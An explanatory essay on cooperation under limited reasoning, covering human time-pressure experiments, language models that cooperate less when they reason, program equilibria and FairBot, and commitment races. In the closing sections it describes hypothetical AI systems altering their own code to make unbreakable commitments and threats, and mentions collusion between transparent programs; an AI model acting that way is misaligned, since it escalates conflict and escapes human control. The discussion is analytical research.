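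The models therefore show that rational players with limits can cooperate, but not that they will. One reason to expect cooperation is that both players prefer it. Another is that tit-for-tat did very well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs. Rubinstein regards such models as stories that clarify ideas, and does not think economic theory is meant to predict the future.

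Cooperation can also be explained without limits on memory or time. Rubinstein mentions a model by Roy Radner in which players are content with a strategy that is almost the best. Defecting in the last of 100 rounds gains 2, an average of 0.02 per round, so such players might not bother. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson drop the assumption that players know each other's options and motives in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982).

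Even a slight doubt that your opponent always defects can be enough to make cooperation worth trying. In a simplified example, if you think your opponent probably always defects but might use tit-for-tat, you could cooperate in the first round, continue if the other player does the same, and defect in round 100. Compared with always defecting, this gains 594 against a tit-for-tat player and loses 2 against a constant defector, so it is worth trying if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 2/596, or about one in 300. An opponent who expects you to reason like this also has a motive to imitate tit-for-tat until near the end.

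Cooperation in a game of known length is therefore weak evidence that the players have limited memory. Showing players a round counter, as Halpern and Pass propose, would be a better test. If players cooperate because keeping count takes memory, the counter should reduce cooperation. It should make little difference if they already know the round number and cooperate because they are unsure about each other.

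## Whether quick decisions are more cooperative

In Mor and Rosenschein's game, players cooperate because stopping to calculate costs them a move. The social heuristics hypothesis makes a related claim about people: they cooperate out of habit, and defect only when they stop to think. The psychologist David Rand and colleagues proposed it to explain why many people are generous to strangers they will never meet again. The hypothesis has three parts:

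1. Most everyday dealings are with people we will meet again, or who can affect our reputation. Cooperation usually pays in these dealings, so most people learn it as a habit.
2. People who decide without much thought apply the habit everywhere, including in anonymous, one-off encounters.
3. People who stop to think see what pays in the situation they are actually in. In a one-off encounter, that is defection.

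Evans and Rand (2018) describe the choice between intuition and deliberation as a trade-off between ease and flexibility. Deliberation takes more effort than intuition, but it lets people adapt to details of the situation that they would otherwise ignore. Some people have learned from experience that selfishness benefits them, and they will defect in a one-off encounter whether or not they deliberate. Hurrying people should therefore increase cooperation on average, because it affects only those with a cooperative habit.

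### The first experiments

Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). The best-known study used a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Four strangers each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common project. The experimenter doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among the four, so a player who contributes a dollar gets back only 50 cents of it. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $8. A player who keeps the $4 while the others contribute theirs gets $10, and the others get $6 each.

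People who decided quickly contributed more. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers also told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. In the laboratory version, with students, the hurried players contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money than the delayed ones.

That figure leaves out everyone who broke the time limit, including about half of the players who were supposed to hurry. With everyone included, the hurried group contributed 49.4% and the delayed group 40.8%. The 8.6-point gap had a confidence interval of −1.8 to 19.0, so it could have been due to chance. It was statistically significant only when the researchers combined this experiment with a similar one online.

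### Twenty-one laboratories try again

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory experiment with 3,596 people in 12 countries. Rand advised on the design, and each of the 21 laboratories registered its plans in advance. These were the differences in contributions between hurried and delayed players, in percentage points:

| | Everyone included | Only those who kept to the time limit |
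|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication | −0.4 | 10.4 |

With all players included, the replication's margin of error ran from −2.6 to 1.9. The result was much the same among players who understood the game (−0.6) and those who had never taken part in a similar study (−2.2).

Only 34% of the hurried players met the deadline, while 92.5% of the delayed players waited long enough. The two columns differ because of the players who missed the deadline. Suppose half of all players decide quickly and contribute 60%, and the other half decide slowly and contribute 40%, whatever the experimenter tells them. Both groups then average 50%. If the researchers drop everyone who missed the deadline, only quick deciders remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to 60%. Almost anyone can wait 10 seconds, so the delayed group still averages 50%. This creates a 10-point gap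 even though time pressure did not change anyone's decision.

Including everyone avoids this problem but can hide a real effect, because many people in the hurried group missed the deadline. The replication is still informative about large effects. If hurrying raised contributions by 10 points among the third who met the deadline and had no effect on the rest, the whole group's average would rise by about 3.5 points, which is outside the margin of error. An effect of 5 points on that third would be inside it. The instructions also affected people who missed the deadline. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried players took about 12 to 15 seconds on average, and delayed players took 22 to 34.

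Rand acknowledged that the result raised "important questions about the existence of a causal effect", according to Medical Xpress (2017), but argued from further analyses that the gap among people who kept to the time limits was real. Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that, because the two groups were equally generous overall, time pressure would then have to make the people who missed the deadline less generous. Nobody has shown that it does.

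*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) describes two other weaknesses of these experiments. Players can think for as long as they like while reading the instructions, before the clock starts, and 10 seconds may be long enough to deliberate. Some later experimenters gave people practice games so they could answer in time, or charged them for each second they took.

### Slow decisions and difficult decisions

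Even if hurrying people doesn't change what they do, there may be another reason the quick deciders in the 2012 studies gave more. People may choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when they are torn. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with drinks. An experimenter who offers people fine ales and cheap bourbons will find that they choose ale quickly, and might conclude that people intuitively prefer ale. An experimenter who offers cheap ales and fine bourbons would conclude that they intuitively prefer bourbon.

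Krajbich and colleagues analyzed an experiment in which 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. Many of the choices favored selfishness, and people took the selfish option 64% of the time. The difference in speed disappeared when the researchers compared choices in which people had equally strong preferences, so it doesn't show that selfishness is intuitive.

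They then repeated the public goods game with players getting back 0.9, 0.5 or 0.3 of each unit they contributed. By changing this return, they could reproduce the 2012 correlation between speed and generosity, remove it or reverse it.

Rand himself helped develop this explanation. *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, by Evans, Dillon and Rand, found that people who gave everything or nothing decided faster than those who gave something in between. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* found that, in repeated games, cooperation was faster than defection among cooperative partners and slower among uncooperative ones. Indecision explained a significant part of the difference. A quick decision is therefore weak evidence that the decision was intuitive. This objection doesn't apply to experiments that randomly assign people to hurry or wait, as long as the analysis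 includes everyone assigned.

### Putting the experiments together

Time pressure is one way to make people rely on intuition. Experimenters have also asked people to remember a string of digits while they decide, tired them out with a demanding task beforehand, had them recall a time when following their intuition worked well, or told them to rely on emotion instead of reason.

Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies that used time pressure and other methods, with 17,647 participants in total. In games where defecting always paid more, encouraging intuition raised cooperation by about 6 percentage points, or 4 when no participants were excluded. In the time-pressure studies alone, the increase without exclusions was 1.3 points.

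Two later analyses added the 21 replications and other new studies, and both included all participants. Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, covered 91 experiments and found an increase of 3.1 points. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, covered 82 experiments with 29,315 people and found an increase of 2.2 points.

Both analyses found that telling people to rely on emotion had an unusually large effect. In Kvarven and colleagues' data, it raised cooperation by about 15 points, although only six experiments used this method. Without those six, the average increase was 1.0 point and not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Rand's average without such experiments was 1.6 points, which was significant (p = 0.009).

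The two sides draw opposite conclusions from similar estimates. For someone with $4 to divide, 1.0 percentage point is 4 cents and 1.6 points is about 6 cents. Kvarven and colleagues calculate that a single study would need about 50,000 people to reliably detect an increase of 1 point, so a small experiment that finds a significant effect has almost certainly overestimated it.

The emotion experiments are hard to interpret. People told to follow their heart may take this as a hint to be generous, and people told to use their head may take it as a hint to look after themselves, so the increase in cooperation may come from people doing what they think the experimenter wants. Alternatively, emotion instructions may be the only method that changes how people decide, but the social heuristics hypothesis gives no reason to expect that. Rand has argued that experiments would find larger effects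 if more people followed the instructions. In Kvarven and colleagues' data, however, studies with higher compliance did not find clearly larger effects.

Some studies found the reverse. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), by Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni, found that people became more selfish under extreme time pressure. Capraro and Cococcioni suggest that people need a moment to recognize that a strange situation resembles a familiar one before the cooperative habit can take over. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021), people with a second task to do cooperated less.

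How an experimenter presents a dilemma can also matter more than time pressure. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) compared a game in which players build up a common fund with one in which they can take from an existing one. Contributions were 13.5 points higher in the first game among decisions made within five seconds, but 1.4 points higher among those that took more than ten seconds. If people who decided quickly were simply following a habit of cooperating, they should have been about equally generous in both games.

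*Altruism, fast and slow* combined 22 studies with more than 12,000 people and found that intuition had an average effect very close to zero on simple gifts, where the recipient has no decision to make. In a 2023 revision of his review, which also covers honesty, Capraro concludes that intuition mainly favors self-preservation: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others, and dislike getting less than others do.

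### How a cooperative habit could evolve

The experiments suggest that time pressure probably does not have a large effect on cooperation in anonymous games. In *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016), Adam Bear and Rand used a mathematical model to address the separate question of whether evolution or learning could produce a cooperative habit that deliberation undermines.

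In the model, two agents meet, and each can give up a payoff of c to give the other a benefit of b. With probability p, the agents will meet again or their reputations are at stake. In that case, both earn b − c if both cooperate, and otherwise both earn 0. With probability 1 − p, the encounter is a one-off, and defecting always saves c.

An agent that acts on intuition can't tell the two kinds of encounter apart, so it makes the same move in both. An agent that deliberates finds out which kind it is in and can choose its move accordingly. Deliberating lowers its payoff by an amount that varies between encounters and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each agent has a threshold, the largest loss it will accept to deliberate.

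The model has two stable outcomes. In one, every agent defects by intuition and never deliberates. If nobody else cooperates, cooperating earns nothing even when two agents will meet again, so deliberating to find out whether they will has no benefit. This outcome is stable for any value of p below 1.

In the other, agents cooperate by intuition but deliberate when it is cheap, and defect if they discover that the encounter is a one-off. Deliberating saves such an agent c with probability 1 − p, so its threshold is c(1 − p). This outcome is stable only if cooperating is the better intuitive response, which means that the gain in encounters with a future must outweigh the loss in the others:

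p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/b.

Suppose helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 4. The cooperative outcome is then stable if more than a quarter of encounters are repeated. If 60% are, agents deliberate whenever doing so lowers their payoff by less than 0.4, which is 40% of the time. Since 40% of encounters are one-off, agents recognize one and defect in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all encounters, and cooperate in the other 84%. Bear and Rand also simulated evolution with these payoffs and found that it favored the cooperative outcome once more than about 30% of encounters were repeated. This threshold is slightly above a quarter because cooperators also have to survive among defectors.

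Bear and Rand found no stable outcome in which agents defect by intuition and deliberate in order to cooperate. In their model, deliberation can only reduce cooperation. Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen showed in 2017 that this result depends on how the costs of deliberation vary.

A simple example shows why. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but only 20% of encounters have a future, and deliberating lowers an agent's payoff by either 0.1 or 1, with equal probability. Suppose also that all the other agents defect by intuition, deliberate when the loss is 0.1, and cooperate if they find that the encounter has a future, so they cooperate in half of such encounters. Deliberating then gains an agent 0.2 × ½ × 3 = 0.3 on average, before subtracting the loss, so it should deliberate when the loss is 0.1 but not when it is 1. When the loss is 1, cooperating without deliberating would earn 0.3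 − 0.8 = −0.5 on average, so the agent should defect by intuition. This pattern is stable, and deliberating makes agents in it more cooperative.

With Bear and Rand's evenly spread deliberation costs, the same pattern breaks down. If fewer agents deliberate, fewer cooperate, which makes deliberating less worthwhile for the others. A supply of low-cost opportunities to deliberate prevents this. The model therefore shows that the social heuristics hypothesis is consistent with evolution, but that evolution could also have produced the opposite habit.

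### Cooperating without looking

Bear and Rand's agents avoid deliberation because it takes time and effort. Another reason to avoid it is that observers may trust people less if they deliberate before helping. A friend who agrees to help you move house without asking how long it will take seems more reliable than one who asks first, even if both help.

Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Nowak explained this with a model in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope that contains the temptation to defect, meaning the amount the player would get by defecting. The temptation is low with probability q and high otherwise. The player chooses whether to look inside, then whether to cooperate or defect. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If it continues, another round follows with probability w.

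Cooperating earns the first player a per round, so a lasting relationship is worth a/(1 − w) on average. Suppose the second player leaves if the first ever looks or defects. A first player who looks will lose the relationship anyway, so it might as well defect and take whatever is in the envelope. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium strategy if

a/(1 − w) ≥ q × (low temptation) + (1 − q) × (high temptation).

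For example, let a be 1 and w be 0.9, so that the relationship is worth 10. The temptation is 2 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3, so it averages 7.4. The first player does better by never looking. A player who did look and found 20 would want to defect, since 20 is more than the relationship is worth.

The second player cares whether the first looks because a partner who looks may defect when the temptation is high. Suppose the second player gains 1 when the first cooperates and loses 5 when the first defects. A partner who keeps looking, and cooperates only when the temptation is low, gives the second player an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 per round, so leaving is better. If the high temptation were only 8, a partner who looked would cooperate anyway, and the second player would have no reason to object.

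Jillian Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested the idea in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one experiment, people could check the exact cost of helping someone before deciding whether to help. In another, the researchers timed how long people considered the cost. Another player then decided how much money to trust them with. Some participants knew that this player would see how they had made the decision, while others knew that the player would see only the decision.

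People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so were trusted more than people who calculated before helping, and they were in fact more trustworthy with the money they were given. If people avoided calculating only to save effort, being watched should have made no difference.

In the anonymous public goods game, nobody sees how long a player takes, so deciding quickly can't earn trust. The replication's null result is therefore no evidence against the idea that people cooperate quickly because it earns trust. In daily life, people may have good reason to help without hesitating, even if hurrying them in a laboratory doesn't make them more generous.

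### Language models that reason

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked whether language models cooperate less when they reason before answering. They gave each model 100 points in games like those above. In the public goods game, a model had to either contribute all its points or keep them all.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Making it write out five or six steps of reasoning first reduced its rate of contributing by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again reduced cooperation by 58%.

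They also compared models built to reason at length with similar models that were not. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

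Cooperation fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the cleanest comparison because it is a single model with its reasoning switched off or on, and its cooperation barely fell. The models in the other pairs also differ in their training, which may explain part of the difference in cooperation. The GPT-4o experiment used a single model too, but the model wrote its own list of steps, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which steers the model towards keeping the points.

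Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds without telling them the number of rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned about five times as much as all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, whose cooperation declined over the rounds. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58% to below 50%. However, o1 became more cooperative when it played with GPT-4o, so its choices depended at least partly on what the others did.

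*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a later study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, used a repeated public goods game in which models could pay to reward or punish each other. Reasoning models such as o1 again had trouble cooperating, while some ordinary models kept cooperation high. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that reasoning need not reduce cooperation.

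Li and Shirado describe their results as parallel to human behavior, but caution that models need not think as people do. The parallel is weak, since reasoning reduced cooperation by more than 70 points in some models, while the best estimates for people are between 1 and 3 points. The causes are probably different too. People's habit of cooperating is thought to come from years of dealings in which cooperation benefited them. Li and Shirado suggest that a model's quick generosity comes from training in which people rewarded helpful and considerate answers.

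The models' instructions also said that future interaction was uncertain. In Bear and Rand's account, deliberation reduces cooperation by revealing that an encounter is a one-off, but these models could not find that out by thinking. Their results are evidence about how particular models behave when they reason, and don't help settle whether people are more generous when they hurry.

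## Commitment and cooperation between agents that predict each other

Li and Shirado's language models had to choose without seeing how the other players would decide. But a computer program can sometimes read another program's source code and predict what the other will do. This makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma even if the players meet only once.

Suppose two players each submit a program that receives the other program's code as input and outputs a move in a game. The pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by replacing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although others had studied similar games since the 1980s.

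The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs, two players who submit it get 3 each. If one player switches to a different program, the other defects and the player who switched gets at most −3, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium.

Program equilibria can also produce many unequal outcomes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's theorem that they can produce any average payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is −3. One player could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the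 time, for average payoffs of −0.2 and 3.8. The first player accepts this because switching to a different program would make the other's program defect, leaving the first player with −3 at most.

Comparing code is a fragile way to cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two programs that cooperate only if their code matches will defect if one contains an extra comment or is in a different programming language. A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written, but it would have to predict the other program, which takes computation.

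Few agents have public code today, and trading firms keep their programs secret because rivals would profit from reading them. But a charity could publish the program that decides its donations. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell conjecture in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that some results about programs with public code may also apply to human institutions, which often have public rules.

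### Simulating the other program

An obvious way to predict a program is to run it. A player could submit a program that simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that move. This works against a program that always makes the same move. But if both players submit this program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, so neither ever makes a move.

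*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple remedy, a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The program at the last level cooperates, and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

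The number of simulations averages (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 19, and the chance of needing 100 or more is about 0.6%.

To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the other player's expected payoff is

8ε − 3 + (6 − 8ε)q.

As long as ε is below 0.75, the other player's payoff is highest when q is 1, at 3. A player who always defects gets −2.6 if ε is 0.05. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. Cooperating without simulating the other player is like the first round, and copying the simulated move is like later rounds.

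A smaller ε leaves less for a defector to exploit but makes the simulation longer. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld agrees that much of this computation is wasteful and suggests a clever compiler could recognize the pattern and skip to the result. The program also cooperates with opponents that would cooperate no matter what it did, even though defecting against them would gain 2.

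With three players, the remedy can fail. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones. The number of simulations tends to keep growing, and the process has only about a 5% chance of finishing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the depth of the simulation in advance. Their programs can then sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation cannot sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

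### Searching for a proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Their version could search forever. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

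When two FairBots meet, they cooperate if the search limit k is large enough. This is surprising because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both will search up to the limit, find nothing and defect. Critch put the problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them either guessed wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □p mean that the statement p has a proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the theorem in this form:

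If the system proves □p → p, then it proves p.

According to Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" only for statements p that it can also prove outright. This is surprising because the conditional only expresses the system's trust in its own proofs.

For the FairBots, let p be the statement that both programs cooperate. If p had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so p would be true. The system can verify this from the code, so it proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, it also proves p.

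Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, so a FairBot with a limit might not find it. Critch proved a version for limited searches. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₖp mean that p has a proof of at most k characters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put the result as follows:

If the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all large k, then for every k above some threshold, p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.

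The proof relies on a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)", where "short" means much fewer than k characters.

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof.
2. The system can check this proof. The check gives a somewhat longer proof of the fact that ψ(k) has a short proof.
3. ψ(k) and this fact together imply p(k). If k is large, the combined proof of p(k) has at most k characters.
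4. By assumption, p(k) is then true.
5. So if ψ(k) has a short proof, p(k) is true. This is equivalent to ψ(k), which means that the argument so far has proved ψ(k).
6. The argument covers all large k at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. For large k, ψ(k) therefore does have a short proof, and p(k) has a proof within the limit.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the threshold, and Levine lists finding it as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues checked the theorem by computer for a specific proof system. They showed that the length of the proof in step 2 is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the original, which is short enough once k is very large. But the sixteenth power of the number of binary digits in k exceeds k until k reaches about 10³². Their bound therefore doesn't show that a practical limit would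 work, although the true threshold may be far lower.

FairBot's limit is also on the length of proofs, not the time spent searching for them. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters, so a real program could not check them all. It would need a faster way to find the right proof, and an opponent simple enough to prove things about. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation partly because it may be impossible to prove how a large neural network will behave.

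Programs that can use proofs can cooperate without depending on the details of each other's code. Suppose each of two different programs cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Critch shows that they will cooperate even if their limits differ, as long as both limits are large enough. A proof-based program can also cooperate with Oesterheld's if it cooperates on finding a proof that "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". This is easy to prove because Oesterheld's program either cooperates without looking or copies its opponent, so both programs cooperate.

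Whether two programs cooperate can depend on what they try to prove. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect will both defect if their limits are large enough, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. The same argument applies here, because a proof that both programs defect would make them both defect.

Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when this program meets FairBot with the same limit, the program cooperates and FairBot defects. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it never cooperates with a defector.

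The outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs have been worked out. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own character limit, that another program's search for a proof will fail. A single proof is enough to show that a search succeeds, but showing that no proof exists may take more characters than the limit allows.

All of this assumes that each program sees the code its opponent will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players could change their programs' moves without changing what the other sees, transparency would add no new outcomes, and both would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In their simulations, programs had partial information about each other, and the more successful ones spread. In one case, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing an opponent they would cooperate with. Everyone ended up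 defecting when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but cooperating when it removed 48%.

### The game of chicken

Being predictable can also help an agent get its way at another's expense. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose these are the payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

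| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The game has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random. In both, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

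Now suppose the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the second driver sees it. The second driver can swerve and get −10, or go straight and get −100. The second driver swerves, so the first gets 10, having gained by giving up an option. Bratman's robot Rosie stuck to its plans to save deliberation, but this kind of commitment works by changing what someone else does. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

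A driver who can predict the other's decision is in the same position as one who sees the other's steering wheel fly out. If one program always goes straight and a second program predicts this and chooses the best reply, the second will swerve. The more sophisticated program then gets −10 and the simple one gets 10.

### When weakness is an advantage

Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet proved a general result of this kind in *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989). Two players repeat a game forever and care about their average payoffs. One must use a finite automaton, while the other has unlimited computing power. The automaton must be able to get from any of its states to any other, which rules out the grim strategy, where a player never forgives a defection.

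Under these conditions, the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative against every automaton. The player experiments until it has learned how the automaton works, then plays the best reply forever. Mistakes along the way do no lasting harm, because the automaton can always return to its earlier states.

Because the limited player knows that its opponent will adapt, it can choose the automaton for which the opponent's best reply suits it most. In chicken, it can use a one-state automaton that always goes straight. The unlimited player eventually learns to swerve in every round, because nothing it does can change the automaton and refusing to swerve would only lower its own payoff.

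The same can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the automaton repeats a cycle of one defection and two cooperations as long as its opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, the automaton defects until the opponent cooperates again, then restarts the cycle. This takes four states. The opponent's best reply is to keep cooperating throughout the cycle, for an average of (−5 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 0.33. The automaton averages (5 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 3.67, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

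Being the weaker player doesn't help in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can then push the automaton's average payoff down to the minimum the automaton can guarantee itself. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and the unlimited player wins if the coins match. It can list every possible automaton and predict each move using the first one on the list that fits the play so far. Each wrong prediction rules out an automaton, and the opponent's automaton is on the list, so the unlimited player makes only finitely many wrong predictions and wins every round after the last one.

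Limited computing power helps a player when the opponent can learn that the player won't change and the opponent's best reply benefits the player. In the game of chicken, two drivers too simple to adapt will crash in every round if both always go straight.

### Commitment races

If an agent can lose by adapting, it may want to commit before it learns what it would have to adapt to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the future of AI, set out the consequences in *The Commitment Races problem*. His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences:

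1. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it knows about if resisting would be worse. In chicken, it swerves.
2. It also makes commitments of its own when it expects others to give in.
3. In conflicts like chicken, an agent therefore gains if others learn of its commitment before they make theirs.
4. Thinking first has a cost. Others may commit in the meantime, and the agent may work out what they have committed to, after which its best choice is to give in.
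5. Thinking is also how an agent finds out which commitments are wise.
6. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit earlier than would be best for all of them, and before it understands the consequences.
7. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments that neither can withdraw.

Kokotajlo stresses that "first" refers to the order in which each agent learns things and makes choices, not to clock time. An agent that commits on Tuesday can still be first if the other agent predicted the commitment on Monday and hadn't yet made its own.

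Agents can make incompatible commitments without malice. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems, A and B, each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. Suppose they have to divide 100 units of a resource, and A can use all of it but B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two shares and gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could use, or about 67 units for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, each will think the other is demanding more than its fair share.

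The argument gives agents a motive to hurry, but the motive has limits. Suppose each driver can either commit to going straight without looking, or wait and see what the other does. If both wait, they both swerve. A driver who thinks the other has committed with probability q expects

10(1 − q) − 100q from committing, and −10q from waiting.

Committing is better only if q, the chance that the other driver also commits, is below 10%. In the equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each commits 10% of the time and they crash 1% of the time. If each driver lost 20 in a crash instead of 100, each would commit half the time and they would crash 25% of the time. A worse crash therefore makes drivers commit less often, but they still sometimes commit.

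Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, so they may be rare among AI systems too. He replies that an AI system could make an unbreakable commitment by altering its own code, which people can't do, and that others would find such commitments easier to believe. He also doubts that AI systems would care as much about their reputations as people do. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

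### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that the time pressure isn't real. It focuses on agents that have no contact and learn about each other only by simulation. Such an agent must commit before it looks at the other's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other to simulate. It can put off the first deadline by choosing not to look, and the second is far away, so it can think for a long time about what to commit to.

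Each agent would still commit without seeing the other's choice, so the essay recommends commitments that limit the damage if they clash. Suppose each agent demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%, because 49 − ½(51 − 47) = 47. The extra punishment discourages greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70%, hoping the other would give in, and still keep 49% if the other didn't.

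This works well only if the demands nearly match. If each agent demanded 60% under the same rule, each would end up with 20%. In the dispute over fair division, A would get about 33 units and B about 17, so they would destroy half of the resource, which is still better than all-out war.

The essay's proposal might have a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent that committed rigidly without knowing about the exception. This seems purely beneficial, because it avoids a fight and can't have encouraged the opponent to commit. But if agents reason this way, an agent that commits rigidly before thinking about such exceptions will win, so the race to commit early starts again.

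In practice, an agent may not be able to avoid predicting its opponent, especially if the opponent is simple or very similar to itself. Agents in contact also can't always choose what they find out. In a game of Chicken, a driver can decide not to simulate the other driver, but will probably still notice if the other driver throws their steering wheel out of the window.

In the discussion that followed the essay, a reader challenged the assumption that agents should give in. Suppose a driver who sees the other commit still goes straight with probability r. Committing then gives the other driver an expected payoff of 10(1 − r) − 100r, which is negative if r is above 1/11, or about 9%. An opponent who predicts this has no reason to commit. The policy works only on opponents who consider it before committing. Against one who has already committed, it adds a 9% chance of a crash with no benefit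 in that encounter.

### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal is to make every commitment tentative at first. The agents would register their commitments with a body they all recognize, such as an international institution or a public computer network. The basic rules are:

- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it before then.
- Each agent submits its decision to keep or withdraw the commitment in encrypted form and reveals it only after the delay, so nobody can use it to put pressure on others in the meantime.
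- An agent's decision can depend on the decision about an earlier commitment, but not a later one.

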